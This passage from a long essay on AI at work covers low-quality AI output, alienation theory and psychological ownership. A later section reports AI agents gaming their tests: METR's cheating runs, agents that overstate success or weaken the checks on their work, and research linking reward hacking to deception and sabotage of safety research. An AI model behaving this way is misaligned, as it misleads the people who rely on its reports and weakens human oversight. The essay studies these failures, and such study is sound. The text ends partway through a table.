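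Asking whether the sender seemed to lack effort raises another problem. de Fine Licht argues that workslop is defined by the output and the tool used to make it, so it is weak evidence of how hard the sender tried. The same hollow document could come from someone who made no effort or from someone who tried but lacked time, training or knowledge of the subject. Readers who suspect AI use tend to assume the sender made no effort. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), many readers took heavy AI use as a sign of laziness, and they judged it more harshly as the disclosed share of AI writing rose. The surveys may therefore partly measure irritation at the use of AI. Two colleagues could give different answers about the same document because only one of them suspected AI.

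The cost estimate is more doubtful than the rest of the 2025 research. It put the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The annual figure is consistent with 40% of staff each losing $186 a month, which comes to $8.9 million. But the estimate leaves out what senders save. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, a blog post with slightly different figures, says that recipients spent 1 hour and 51 minutes on each instance, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. By those figures, the sender avoided about an hour and a half of work. If using AI took the sender almost no time, the company lost a net 20 minutes, less than a fifth of the recipient's time on which the cost estimate is based.

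The total is also small compared with the time people say AI saves them. If 38% of desk workers lose 3.4 hours a month, the average over all of them is 1.3 hours, or less than 1% of a full-time month. American workers in the survey by Lazer and colleagues reported savings that average at least four hours a month across all workers. People can overestimate what AI saves them, as programmers did in METR's first trial, so the real margin may be much narrower. Even so, the surveys don't support the Harvard Business Review headline's claim that workslop is destroying productivity.

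Even where the firm gains overall, particular people bear the burden. de Fine Licht gives the example of a worker who saves 30 minutes by sending unchecked AI output that takes a colleague an hour to deal with, and argues that the sender's benefit is a weak excuse for burdening someone else. In this view, sending workslop is wrong when the burden is substantial, the sender could reasonably have avoided it, and it would not have arisen without AI. Sending it may be permissible when an impossible workload makes it unavoidable. Managers then carry more of the responsibility, because they set the workload and decide whether appraisals reward volume.

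An employer that measures output by counting documents makes the reader's burden worse. It credits the sender with a finished report but gives the reader no credit for repairing it, so the reader has a reason to pass poor reports on as they are.

### Trials in which AI improved the writing

Experiments on professional writing give a much more favourable picture. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report one they ran in Argentina in late 2025 with 1,174 adults. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, analysed several sources of information about a business problem, and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, were given an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to about $18 for performing well.

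The assistant made the replies far better. Among less educated participants, those with AI scored 1.24 standard deviations higher than those without it, so the average AI user in this group did better than roughly nine in ten of the non-users. More educated participants gained 0.83 standard deviations. The gap between the two education groups shrank by three quarters.

Cruces and colleagues also summarise earlier trials:

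- Noy and Zhang (2023) gave ChatGPT to professionals from a group of 444, all with college degrees. They wrote faster, and the quality of their work rose by 0.45 standard deviations.
- In a trial with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, finished them 25% faster and raised their quality by more than 40%, on tasks that the AI could handle.

On a task beyond the abilities of GPT-4, the model used in the consulting trial, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). This exception matters more here than the trial's gains. Models have improved a great deal since then and may well manage that task now, but readers still have difficulty telling wrong answers from right ones because both can be written equally fluently. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents,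 where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts as faulty, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which AI suggestions of single sentences did not improve people's writing, but suggestions of whole paragraphs improved both quality and productivity. Writers who got paragraphs felt less ownership of the text.

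Participants in the Argentine experiment who relied heavily on the assistant produced strong replies even if they put in little time or effort. Text that took little effort is therefore not necessarily worthless, but the boss in the scenario could not have told from the reply who understood the problem. Straight after the task, the researchers took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause. Heavy AI users explained it substantially better only if they had also worked at the task. On average, people with AI did no worse than those without it, so the assistant had not simply done their thinking for them, but the polished replies hid large differences in understanding.

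Readers can have more work even when average quality rises. Suppose a department sends 100 reports a month, of which 20 are poor. With AI, it sends 250, of which 25 are poor. The share of poor reports has halved, but readers receive five more of them and have to look through 250 reports to find them. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where the average score rose, but applications per job more than doubled and employers looked at a smaller share of them.

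The trials also did not test for missing context, the problem that recipients complain about most. Participants had everything they needed in the materials, and graders marked each reply by itself. In an office, the reader often knows things that neither the sender nor the AI does, such as what the client rejected last month. Liebscher says that workslop tends to be too long, hard to read or missing critical context. Better models will probably reduce factual errors sooner than they fix missing context, unless employers also give them access to the relevant correspondence and meetings.

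AI-written text does not seem to be slow to read in itself. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 496 human articles while keeping their content, then estimated reading times with a model trained on eye-movement records. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, so they would take more time per word, but they were shorter and would take slightly less time overall. But the AI started from complete articles. An office worker who asks for a five-page report with a two-line prompt gives the AI far less to work with, and the reader has to find out how much of what it added is true.

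A trial could settle whether AI writing saves an organisation time by giving AI to some senders at random, then timing both the senders and the people who had to act on their documents. The writing trials measured the senders and their text, and the surveys asked recipients only about documents that annoyed them.

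## Whether counted, low-value work alienates the people who do it

Low-value output takes up the time of the people who produce it as well as those who read it. Critics argue that producing it also alienates people. They claim that the work is useless, that the people doing it feel it is useless, and that metrics cause the feeling. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. An analyst may take pride in reports that are archived unread, and some people who do necessary work feel that it is pointless.

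### Marx's four forms, applied to one analyst

In *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx described four ways in which wage labour separates people from something that ought to be theirs. He started from workers who became poorer the more wealth they produced, but he did not think higher wages would end alienation, because the problem lay in people's relation to their work. His argument may therefore also apply to well-paid office jobs.

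An analyst at an insurance company might have to file eight reports a month that nobody reads, but that the company counts for the annual appraisal.

Marx wrote that the product confronts the worker as "something alien, as a power independent of the producer". The analyst's reports belong to the company, as nearly all employees' work does, but the analyst's future depends on how many are counted, and a good year may only raise next year's target.

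The analyst is also alienated from the activity of writing the reports. For Marx, alienated work is only a means to something else, such as wages, and people avoid it as soon as nothing compels them to do it. The analyst would stop writing these reports the day the company stopped counting them, but might happily spend an afternoon on an underwriter's question about flood claims.

Marx also thought that human beings can make things freely and consciously, and that alienated work reduces this capacity to a way of staying alive. The analyst learned to work out why claims rise, but the reports need only a plausible paragraph under each heading, so most of that ability goes unused.

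Alienation from other people follows from the other forms of alienation, since work that doesn't belong to the worker belongs to somebody else. The analyst deals with a manager who checks the count and with colleagues who compete on it, but never with a reader. *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) draws on the philosopher Jon Elster's interpretation of Marx, in which people realise their abilities only if others can observe and confirm or deny them. By that argument, an unread report may be worse for its writer than one a reader criticises harshly.

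Marx would have said much the same about an analyst whose reports saved the company millions, although a useful report at least gives its writer a reason to care about it and somebody to satisfy. Alienation in Marx's sense is a situation rather than a feeling, so a cheerful analyst would be alienated too.

### Turning alienation into survey questions

To measure alienation, sociologists needed something people could report about themselves. In 1959 the American sociologist Melvin Seeman divided alienation into five kinds of experience or expectation. The statements in the last column illustrate how a survey might put each one to the analyst.

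| Seeman's term | Meaning | Statement for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | Expecting that one's own actions can't bring about the results one wants | "Nothing I do affects which reports we have to write" |
| Meaninglessness | Being unable to tell what to believe or what will follow from acting on it | "I can't tell what my reports are for" |
| Normlessness | Expecting that reaching a goal takes behaviour others disapprove of | "You have to pad the count to get a good appraisal" |
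| Isolation | Placing little value on what one's society values highly | "I don't care about the things this company celebrates" |
| Self-estrangement | Doing something only for rewards outside the activity | "I write them only because of the appraisal" |

Normlessness describes gaming rather well, which Marx's four forms do not.

Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) applied this approach to American factory workers but left out normlessness. For Blauner, meaninglessness meant that workers could not see how their task fitted into the whole. He compared printing, textiles, car assembly and chemicals, and found alienation worst on the car assembly line. Operators in automated chemical plants had more freedom, so he expected advanced technology to reduce alienation.

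Surveys made it possible to compare jobs, but they no longer counted contented workers as alienated. An employer could therefore lower the measured level with friendlier supervisors while controlling the work as tightly as before. The question of who owns the product also received less attention, though some evidence suggests this omission mattered less than a Marxist would expect. *Occupational structure and alienation*, a 1976 paper quoted in the online bibliography For Work / Against Work, found that conditions preventing people from directing their own work were more strongly related to feelings of alienation than ownership or rank was. Software that scores people can remove self-direction without changing who owns anything. But the paper measured felt alienation, so it can't settle whether Marx was right about the kind that people don't notice.

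Researchers have also questioned whether meaninglessness belongs on Seeman's list. Soffia and colleagues note that many now treat it as a cause or result of alienation rather than a part of it. An analyst who calls the reports pointless is therefore not necessarily describing alienation, even in the survey researchers' own terms.

### Graeber's claim about pointless jobs

In a 2013 essay and the book *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber argued that huge numbers of people, especially in offices, do paid work so pointless or harmful that even they "cannot justify its existence", yet have to pretend otherwise. He distinguished these jobs, which may pay very well, from useful jobs with bad pay and conditions, such as cleaning.

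Graeber attributed pointless jobs to "managerial feudalism". He argued that as finance came to dominate rich economies from the 1970s, powerful people gained more from appropriating wealth than from producing it, and spent some of it on retinues that displayed their rank. Graduates with student debts took the jobs. The personal secretaries whom Braverman described as marks of status would be an early example of such retinues.

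Much of Graeber's evidence came from people who had read his essay and written in with their own stories. He also relied on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37% of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. That is a demanding standard, since a plumber may be useful to the neighbours without contributing to the world. Graeber then added the jobs that support pointless jobs, assuming they made up 37% of the remaining 63%, which brings the total to about 60%. Soffia and colleagues object that YouGov had already polled people in those supporting jobs, so any who thought their job pointless were already in the 37%.

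### Three tests of the claim

Dur and van Lent (*Socially Useless Jobs*, 2018), Soffia and colleagues, and Walo (*‘Bullshit’ After All?*, 2023) tested Graeber's ideas on larger and more systematic samples.

| | Dur and van Lent | Soffia and colleagues | Walo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | International Social Survey Program, over 100,000 workers in 47 countries, 1989 to 2015 | European Working Conditions Survey, 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries in 2015, with earlier waves | Survey of 1,811 American workers in 2015 |
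| Wording | "My job is useful to society" | How often "you have the feeling of doing useful work" | How often they had the feeling of doing useful work and of making a positive impact on community and society |
| Answers taken to mean "useless" | Disagree or strongly disagree | Rarely or never | Rarely or never |
| Share in 2015 | 8%, with another 17% undecided | 4.8% | 19% |
| Trend | None | Down from about 7% in 2005 | – |

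All three shares are far below Graeber's 37 to 60%, and much of the difference among them probably comes from how the questions were worded. Dur and van Lent found that more than 14% of finance managers and of sales, marketing and public relations professionals thought their jobs useless to society. In the European survey, only 1.9% of business and administration professionals rarely or never felt that they were doing useful work. A marketing manager can easily believe that a campaign helped the company but nobody else.

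The European data contradict Graeber on almost every other point too. Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport were the most likely to feel that their work was useless, at 15.2%. The share was 9.7% among refuse workers and others in elementary jobs, though Graeber had used refuse collection as an example of plainly useful work. Young British graduates, who have the largest student debts in Europe, were half as likely as other young people to feel that their work was useless (7.2% against 14.6%).

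Walo's American data support Graeber more strongly. People in the occupations Graeber named, except law, were more likely to call their work socially useless, even after Walo allowed for working conditions, alienation and social contact. PsyPost (2023) quotes Walo as concluding that "certain types of work are in fact useless to society". This claim goes beyond the data, because people in finance may have absorbed a general opinion that finance is useless. The University of Zurich quotes a more cautious statement from Walo, that such judgements depend on factors that may have nothing to do with actual usefulness, since bad conditions can make useful work seem pointless.

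Dur and van Lent say they can't judge how useful the jobs really are. Looking at the output is more informative. The repeated AI queries at MedTech Corp, for example, were fairly clearly a waste, whatever the senders felt about them. A company could also check whether anyone had opened the analyst's reports, or whether one had ever changed a decision.

All three surveys also asked about whole jobs. An analyst who spends one week in four on unread reports and the rest on good work would presumably answer that the job was useful "most of the time", so these figures could miss a lot of low-value work. Graeber tried to include such work by citing a report in which American office workers spent 46% of their time on things like email, administration and wasteful meetings. But answering email isn't necessarily pointless, so 46% is too high an estimate of low-value work. The 2015 data also predate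 any effects of generative AI or AI-use targets.

### What the feeling costs people

Most people dislike having a job they consider useless. In the 2015 international survey, about 77% of workers said a socially useful job was important to them. Dur and van Lent found that, among these workers, those who thought their job was useless had job satisfaction 45% of a standard deviation lower, about as large a difference as for those who lacked job security. Higher pay did not seem to make up for it. In the European survey, British workers who felt useless at work averaged 49.3 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, compared with 64.5 for the others, though depressed people may also be quicker to call their work useless.

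Experiments avoid that problem. Dur and van Lent cite several, including one by Dan Ariely and colleagues (2008) that is unusually close to the analyst's situation. Participants searched sheets of paper for pairs of letters and earned a little less for each successive sheet. When the experimenter put finished sheets on a pile without looking at them, participants stopped sooner than when the experimenter looked the sheets over first, and almost as soon as when they watched their sheets go into a shredder. So merely ignoring someone's work can reduce their motivation to do it.

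### Why Soffia and colleagues blame management

Soffia and colleagues compared nearly 60 features of people's jobs with how often they felt useful. Thirteen had a rank correlation of more than 0.2 with the feeling. These were among them:

- having a boss who respects them as a person, 0.32
- being able to apply their own ideas, 0.32
- having enough time to get the job done, 0.29
- being involved in improving how the work is organised, 0.26
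- being consulted before objectives are set, 0.23

Six of the thirteen concerned the quality of management, and most of the others concerned participation or support. Soffia and colleagues argue that if the feeling simply reflected a job's value, it would be common in the occupations Graeber thought worthless and rare among cleaners and refuse collectors, but it doesn't follow that pattern. They conclude that disrespect, time pressure and a lack of say stop people from using and developing their abilities, and that this form of alienation makes even valuable work feel useless.

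There is good evidence that feeling useless at work is a poor guide to a job's social value, but weaker evidence that management causes the feeling. A correlation of 0.32 leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained, and people in a bad mood may rate both their boss and their usefulness lower. Bad management and pointless work may not be rival explanations, because a boss who respects an analyst is less likely to demand reports that nobody reads. Good managers may therefore make people feel useful partly by giving them useful work.

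Dur and van Lent compared 14 countries and found no link between a country's share of useless jobs and its average quality of management. Soffia and colleagues reply that a national average is a poor measure of an individual's boss. This seems right, particularly as the averages covered only manufacturing.

### Do metrics cause the feeling?

People often have no say in their objectives under scoring systems, but that is an indirect argument against metrics. Several of the European indicators covered what sets people's pace of work, and none of those reached the 0.2 threshold. Pooled studies have linked monitoring to slightly lower job satisfaction, which is not the same as feeling less useful.

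*Can Work Be Meaningful Under Algorithmic Management?* (García-Ruiz and Rocchi, 2025) gives a philosophical reason to expect a connection. It starts from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which uses "practice" to mean a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as painting, farming or nursing. A practice has internal goods, which people can get only by doing it well, such as a fine portrait or a painter's way of life. Money, status and power are external goods, which people can get in many other ways. Hospitals, firms and other institutions have to supply external goods to keep a practice going. The danger is that pursuing those goods takes priority over the practice.

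Ratings can alienate people from their work. Experienced practitioners are the main judges of good work, but anyone can read a score. Once the score decides who gets money and attention, workers have reason to care more about it than about the standards of their trade. People also learn those standards by trying to meet them, so workers who chase the score may never learn them. An experienced colleague could tell a new analyst that a report had mistaken noise for a trend, but the report would still add to the analyst's count.

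MacIntyre's claim goes further than Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which a bonus shifts the worker's effort but does not change the worker's preferences. If MacIntyre is right, abolishing the bonus after ten years might not bring the good work back, because the staff would no longer know how to do it, or want to.

García-Ruiz and Rocchi argue about what work should offer people and do not measure how often scores have this effect. Many of their examples are drivers and freelancers on platforms, whose public ratings determine whether they get any work. Salaried professionals usually have other protection for their standards, and the social workers Jessica Hornig studied kept to theirs despite the scoring. Practitioners' standards can also be self-serving or unfair to newcomers. MacIntyre made the same complaint about human managers long before this software existed, but García-Ruiz and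 Rocchi think algorithmic management is different in kind, partly because a worker can't argue with an automated rating about what the work is for.

To show that metrics cause alienation, researchers would need to change the metric for some people and then ask them about their work. MedTech Corp's branches cut their AI quota at different times, which would have suited such a survey, but the published results cover only queries and sales. The closest evidence comes from AI safety systems at work. In a 2026 survey experiment, the economist Milena Nikolova found that these systems could reduce important aspects of job quality other than pay, while people's view of a fair wage changed little. This may not hold for performance scores, because people may mind being ranked more or less than being protected.

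### Ownership and motivation when AI does part of the work

Research on AI-assisted work has focused on psychological ownership, the sense that a piece of work is one's own. This is probably the closest measure in current experiments to Marx's idea of workers' separation from the product.

In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) gave 800 people 15 minutes to read 15 documents and prepare for a negotiation over food aid. Some worked unaided, some had a chatbot, and some had a chatbot plus a structured analysis that the AI either completed beforehand or built up as they talked to it. People with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more of what an expert would have covered. But their sense of ownership was 0.42 standard deviations lower, which puts the average AI user below about two thirds of those who worked unaided. The structured tools reduced ownership more than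 the chatbot alone did.

The participants did not feel less in control, with average ratings between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in every group. They felt they had directed the work but that the result wasn't quite theirs. In Marx's terms, they were partly alienated from the product of their work but not from the activity. Fewer than half of the people who entered the study were included in the analysis, and completion differed between groups, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

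How people use AI also matters. Researchers at Penn State and the University of Southern California had 270 professionals write without AI, collaborate with it, or copy and paste its answers. Copying reduced people's sense of ownership by nearly 20%, according to Penn State. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that it also reduced their confidence in their abilities and their sense that the work was meaningful by 10%, compared with writing without AI. Yet the people who copied enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the outcome, so a survey of job satisfaction would have shown an improvement.

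People seem to feel more ownership of a text when they contribute more to it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor. In one, participants did not feel that postcards written entirely by AI were theirs, but they did not name the AI as the author either. Employees who put their names on AI-generated reports may likewise not feel that the reports are theirs.

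*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals written by AI, especially if they started with little confidence in themselves. Participants who felt more ownership were more likely to start acting on their goals. Monitored employees have usually already lost the chance to set their own goals.

In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed people identical advertising slogans and credited them either to AI or to a person. People who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and were willing to put less effort into it. In an article for Brookings, the researchers describe the effect on meaning as small and the effect on effort as sizeable. The participants only judged the slogans and did not work with an AI system, so the experiment applies better to a colleague who has to finish somebody else's AI draft than to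 the person who generated it.

### More work, and sometimes more satisfaction

People may also take on more when AI makes tasks easier. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye observed people at work and in meetings, and the study draws on more than 40 interviews. Ye described three changes in an interview with Counts, who writes for the university's business school. Employees did tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the pauses in their day disappeared. They also did several things at once, such as running AI agents in the background while reviewing code.

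Often nobody had asked them to do this. While prompting and experimenting, people described a sense of momentum and being able to do more than before. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye worries that employers will come to treat the extra output as normal, which would make voluntary effort a requirement. Burawoy's machine operators kept to an output ceiling to guard against this.

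This research covers one company, has no comparison group and is still in progress, but it suggests that work can become more intense without metrics. It is less clear that the employees were alienated, because someone who builds a tool they could never have built before is using more of their abilities, even if they do it in the evening.

Other studies report that AI makes work more satisfying. *The influence of generative artificial intelligence usage on employees’ innovative job performance* (2026) links generative AI use to higher job satisfaction, because it helps employees acquire knowledge and share it with colleagues. Satisfied employees may also be more willing to try new tools, which could explain part of the link. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (2026) cites research in which people found work more satisfying and meaningful when they treated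 AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the result. Working this way is roughly the opposite of copying and pasting, so the finding fits the ownership experiments better than it first appears to.

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* concludes that AI's effect on motivation depends largely on how much discretion workers have in using it. Those with discretion may rearrange their jobs around the parts they find worthwhile, while those whose AI tools are tied to algorithmic evaluation may just do what the system prescribes.

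The experiments on ownership also used tasks with some purpose, which the analyst's reports lack. If the analyst handed eight unread reports to an AI, they would lose a sense of ownership that was hardly worth having, and might gain several days for the underwriter's question about flood claims. But if the company noticed the reports arriving faster and raised the target to sixteen, the analyst would be checking unwanted reports instead of writing them.

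## AI agents that meet the measure and people who check them

An employee with a quota can now hand the work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. A programmer who has to merge more pull requests can tell an agent to keep working until the code passes its automatic tests. Those tests may not cover everything colleagues need, just as a count of reports doesn't measure whether the reports were right. Both the agent and the programmer can therefore meet their targets without fully achieving the purpose of the work.

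Developers also use scores to train agents in the first place. They reinforce outputs that earn high user ratings, good benchmark results or passed tests, and each of these stands in for something else, as Rogero explains in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey of the evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. AI researchers speak of reward hacking when a model reaches a high score in a way its developers did not intend. That is gaming under another name, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, draw the parallel directly. They apply Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to AI agents that pursue the measured part of a task and neglect the rest. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.)

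### How agents game their tests

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled human. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out.

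METR's estimate of the task length the model could handle was about 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have counted the runs as successes and reached the highest estimate, about 24 times the lowest.

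Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it from gaming its task. Rogero reproduces a 2025 METR test in which a model gamed its task in 80% of attempts. The rate was the same when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. Gaming also occurs in ordinary use. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. Studies conflict on whether more capable models do this more often, so a firm can't assume that the next model will fix the problem.

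### Why checking might become the scarce work

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on this gap. In their theory, machines take over measurable tasks, because a reliable score gives an AI system something to optimise. Economists used to think that machines take over routine tasks. Computing power and accumulated data keep reducing the cost of automating measurable tasks, and a firm automates once that cost falls below the wage.

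Checking the result does not get cheaper in the same way. Its cost in the model is

cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome shows ÷ checker's experience

A faulty line of code can show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to show, and someone has to answer for it in the meantime. A firm checks the work only when it is willing to pay for checking. The dangerous tasks are therefore those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. In corporate strategy, for example, an agent can produce good quarterly figures and persuasive documents long before anyone finds out that the plan was wrong. Firms use AI for such tasks anyway because they get the savings now and other people bear part of any later damage.

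Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can cheaply do 40% of all tasks and that people can check half of them, regardless of difficulty. AI then does 20% of all tasks with a check and 20% without. If computing power doubles and AI can do 80% of tasks, both shares rise to 40%, so the unchecked share doubles even though people are no worse at checking.

The theory predicts that people become worse at checking. Experience comes from practice and fades over time, so it settles at a level proportional to how much practice people get. If automation takes away a fifth of the routine work juniors learn from, and nothing replaces that practice, experience eventually falls by a fifth. In the example, people can then afford to check only 40% of tasks, so AI does 32% of tasks with a check and 48% without one. Catalini and colleagues call the worst outcome a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity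 grows quickly but much of it serves nobody's purpose.

An organisation might not notice this happening, as a model of scientific reviewing shows. In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, You, Cao and Gurevych (2026) assume that reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by appearance. If r is the noise in those quick judgements relative to the real differences in quality, the correlation between a paper's score and its quality is

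1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

When reviewers receive four times as many papers as they can check, q is 0.25, and with r = 1 the correlation is still 0.8. Authors compare the reward for real research with the reward for polish, which they get only if nobody checks. If the first bit of effort on research brings a reward of 1 and the same effort on polish brings 1.2 if nobody checks, polish brings 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 on average, and authors still do some research. If AI raises the 1.2 to 1.4, the average is 1.05 and they do none. The formula assumes the quality of papers is fixed, so scores can still look trustworthy after authors have stopped doing real research.

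### How strong the theory is

Catalini and colleagues do not fit their framework to data, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions. The strongest assumption is that AI work adds to output only if someone can verify it. But a correct report is useful even if nobody checked it, and firms have always relied on a lot of human work they never inspected. The theory is more convincing about errors that are rare, expensive and slow to appear than about everyday drafts.

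Catalini and colleagues also treat experience inconsistently. In their main model, experienced people check faster, so losing them makes checking more expensive. In an extension, wages rise faster with experience than speed does, so an experienced person costs more per check. Taken literally, this means checking gets cheaper as experience declines. Catalini and colleagues presumably mean that experts can charge more as they become rare, but the extension's equation does not include that.

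AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to try this and warn that a checker trained on similar data will have the same blind spots as the agent. Their model includes a penalty for this, but they don't estimate its size, which greatly affects how many errors get through. If an agent writes 1,000 reports and 100 are wrong, a checker that catches 90% of the errors misses 10, while one that shares the agent's blind spots and catches half misses 50.

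Some checks avoid the problem because they are much easier than the work. People can test whether a mathematical proof is correct without knowing how a model found it, and Catalini et al. accept that AI is safe to use in such cases. You et al. similarly want AI to test a paper's claims and leave evidence that others can inspect, instead of predicting what score a reviewer would give. It is unclear how much office work could become this easy to check. Calculations probably could, but advice on whether to buy a company probably could not.

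### Code that passes its tests and still gets refused

Programming gives the clearest measurements of the gap between a score and useful work. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a shared software project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automatic tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

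| Model | Passed the tests (of 95 tasks) | What the maintainers' reviews added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable changes, but also more that failed to solve the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly any more acceptable changes, but more that failed only on code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
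| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the test score rose by nine tasks, while the number of changes that a maintainer would accept barely changed. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the test score rose only a little and quality improved more. METR does not conclude that AI can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. All five models are also old now.

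Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that tries to score code changes as a maintainer would judge them. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote the criteria, and a change with any fault that would block a merge scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. One task asked for a single new function to print every warning in a program. The model used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The program printed the same text either way, but anyone who later changed the function could have split the warning in two.

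Those scores are already out of date, and developers have since released stronger models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a later revision in *FrontierCode 1.1* and notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0. The 1.1 revision also gave zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions on the internet.

Benchmarks lose value as developers come to rely on them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", a term for tests whose answers have probably leaked into training data, and recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a maker of programming tools, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. Looking up a known fix is sensible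 in an office, but a test run that does so doesn't show whether the model could have found the fix itself.

Real projects show the same difficulty. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which most pull requests by Claude Code were merged, but nearly half only after a person had revised them. It cites another, of 1,210 merged bug fixes, in which being merged was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on 717 pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. It concludes that the outcome alone doesn't show how well an agent did, because reviewers often helped.

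Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes and found that many were rejected because of failed tests or incomplete work, but others because of timing and workflow problems. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests and found that the main reason for rejection was that reviewers had abandoned them. One reviewer complained, "This is a LOT to review".

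### Where an agent differs from an employee

An AI agent has no career, so it has no reason to hold back output to avoid a tougher target next year, as Burawoy's machine operators did. It also doesn't tire before a month-end deadline. But it has no professional reputation to protect, which is one reason people keep doing work that nobody measures.

An employer can remove a bonus that distorts people's work, but an AI agent receives no bonus while it works. Its habits come from the scores that developers used in training, which may be why a line in the prompt has so little effect. This resembles MacIntyre's worry about people who chase a score for years. Rogero cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to game their training tasks also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable reduced the deception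 and sabotage, though researchers don't fully understand why and the method has gaps.

Developers can run the same agent on a task a thousand times, read its logs and close a loophole for every copy at once, which no employer can do with staff. But every copy shares any fault the developers miss. In a department of a hundred analysts, some will resist a bad metric, and managers can compare their work with the rest.

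### The person who checks

Employers often respond to these faults by having a person approve the agent's work. In a 2020 paper that Catalini and colleagues discuss, Susan Athey and colleagues showed how this can fail. People put less effort into learning about a decision when an AI usually makes it, because what they learn rarely affects the result. A firm may therefore do better to leave decisions with people, even though the AI predicts better than they do, or even to spend less on making the AI reliable.

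An invented example shows how that can happen. A reviewer at an insurance company can spend 3 units of effort studying a batch of claims. Being informed is worth 10 units to the reviewer, but only if they make the decision. The AI is right 90% of the time, an informed reviewer 95% and an uninformed one 50%.

| Share of claims the AI decides | Expected value of studying | Does the reviewer study? | Correct decisions overall |
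|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | 95% |
| 60% | 4 | Yes | 92% |
| 80% | 2 | No | 82% |
| 100% | 0 | No | 90% |

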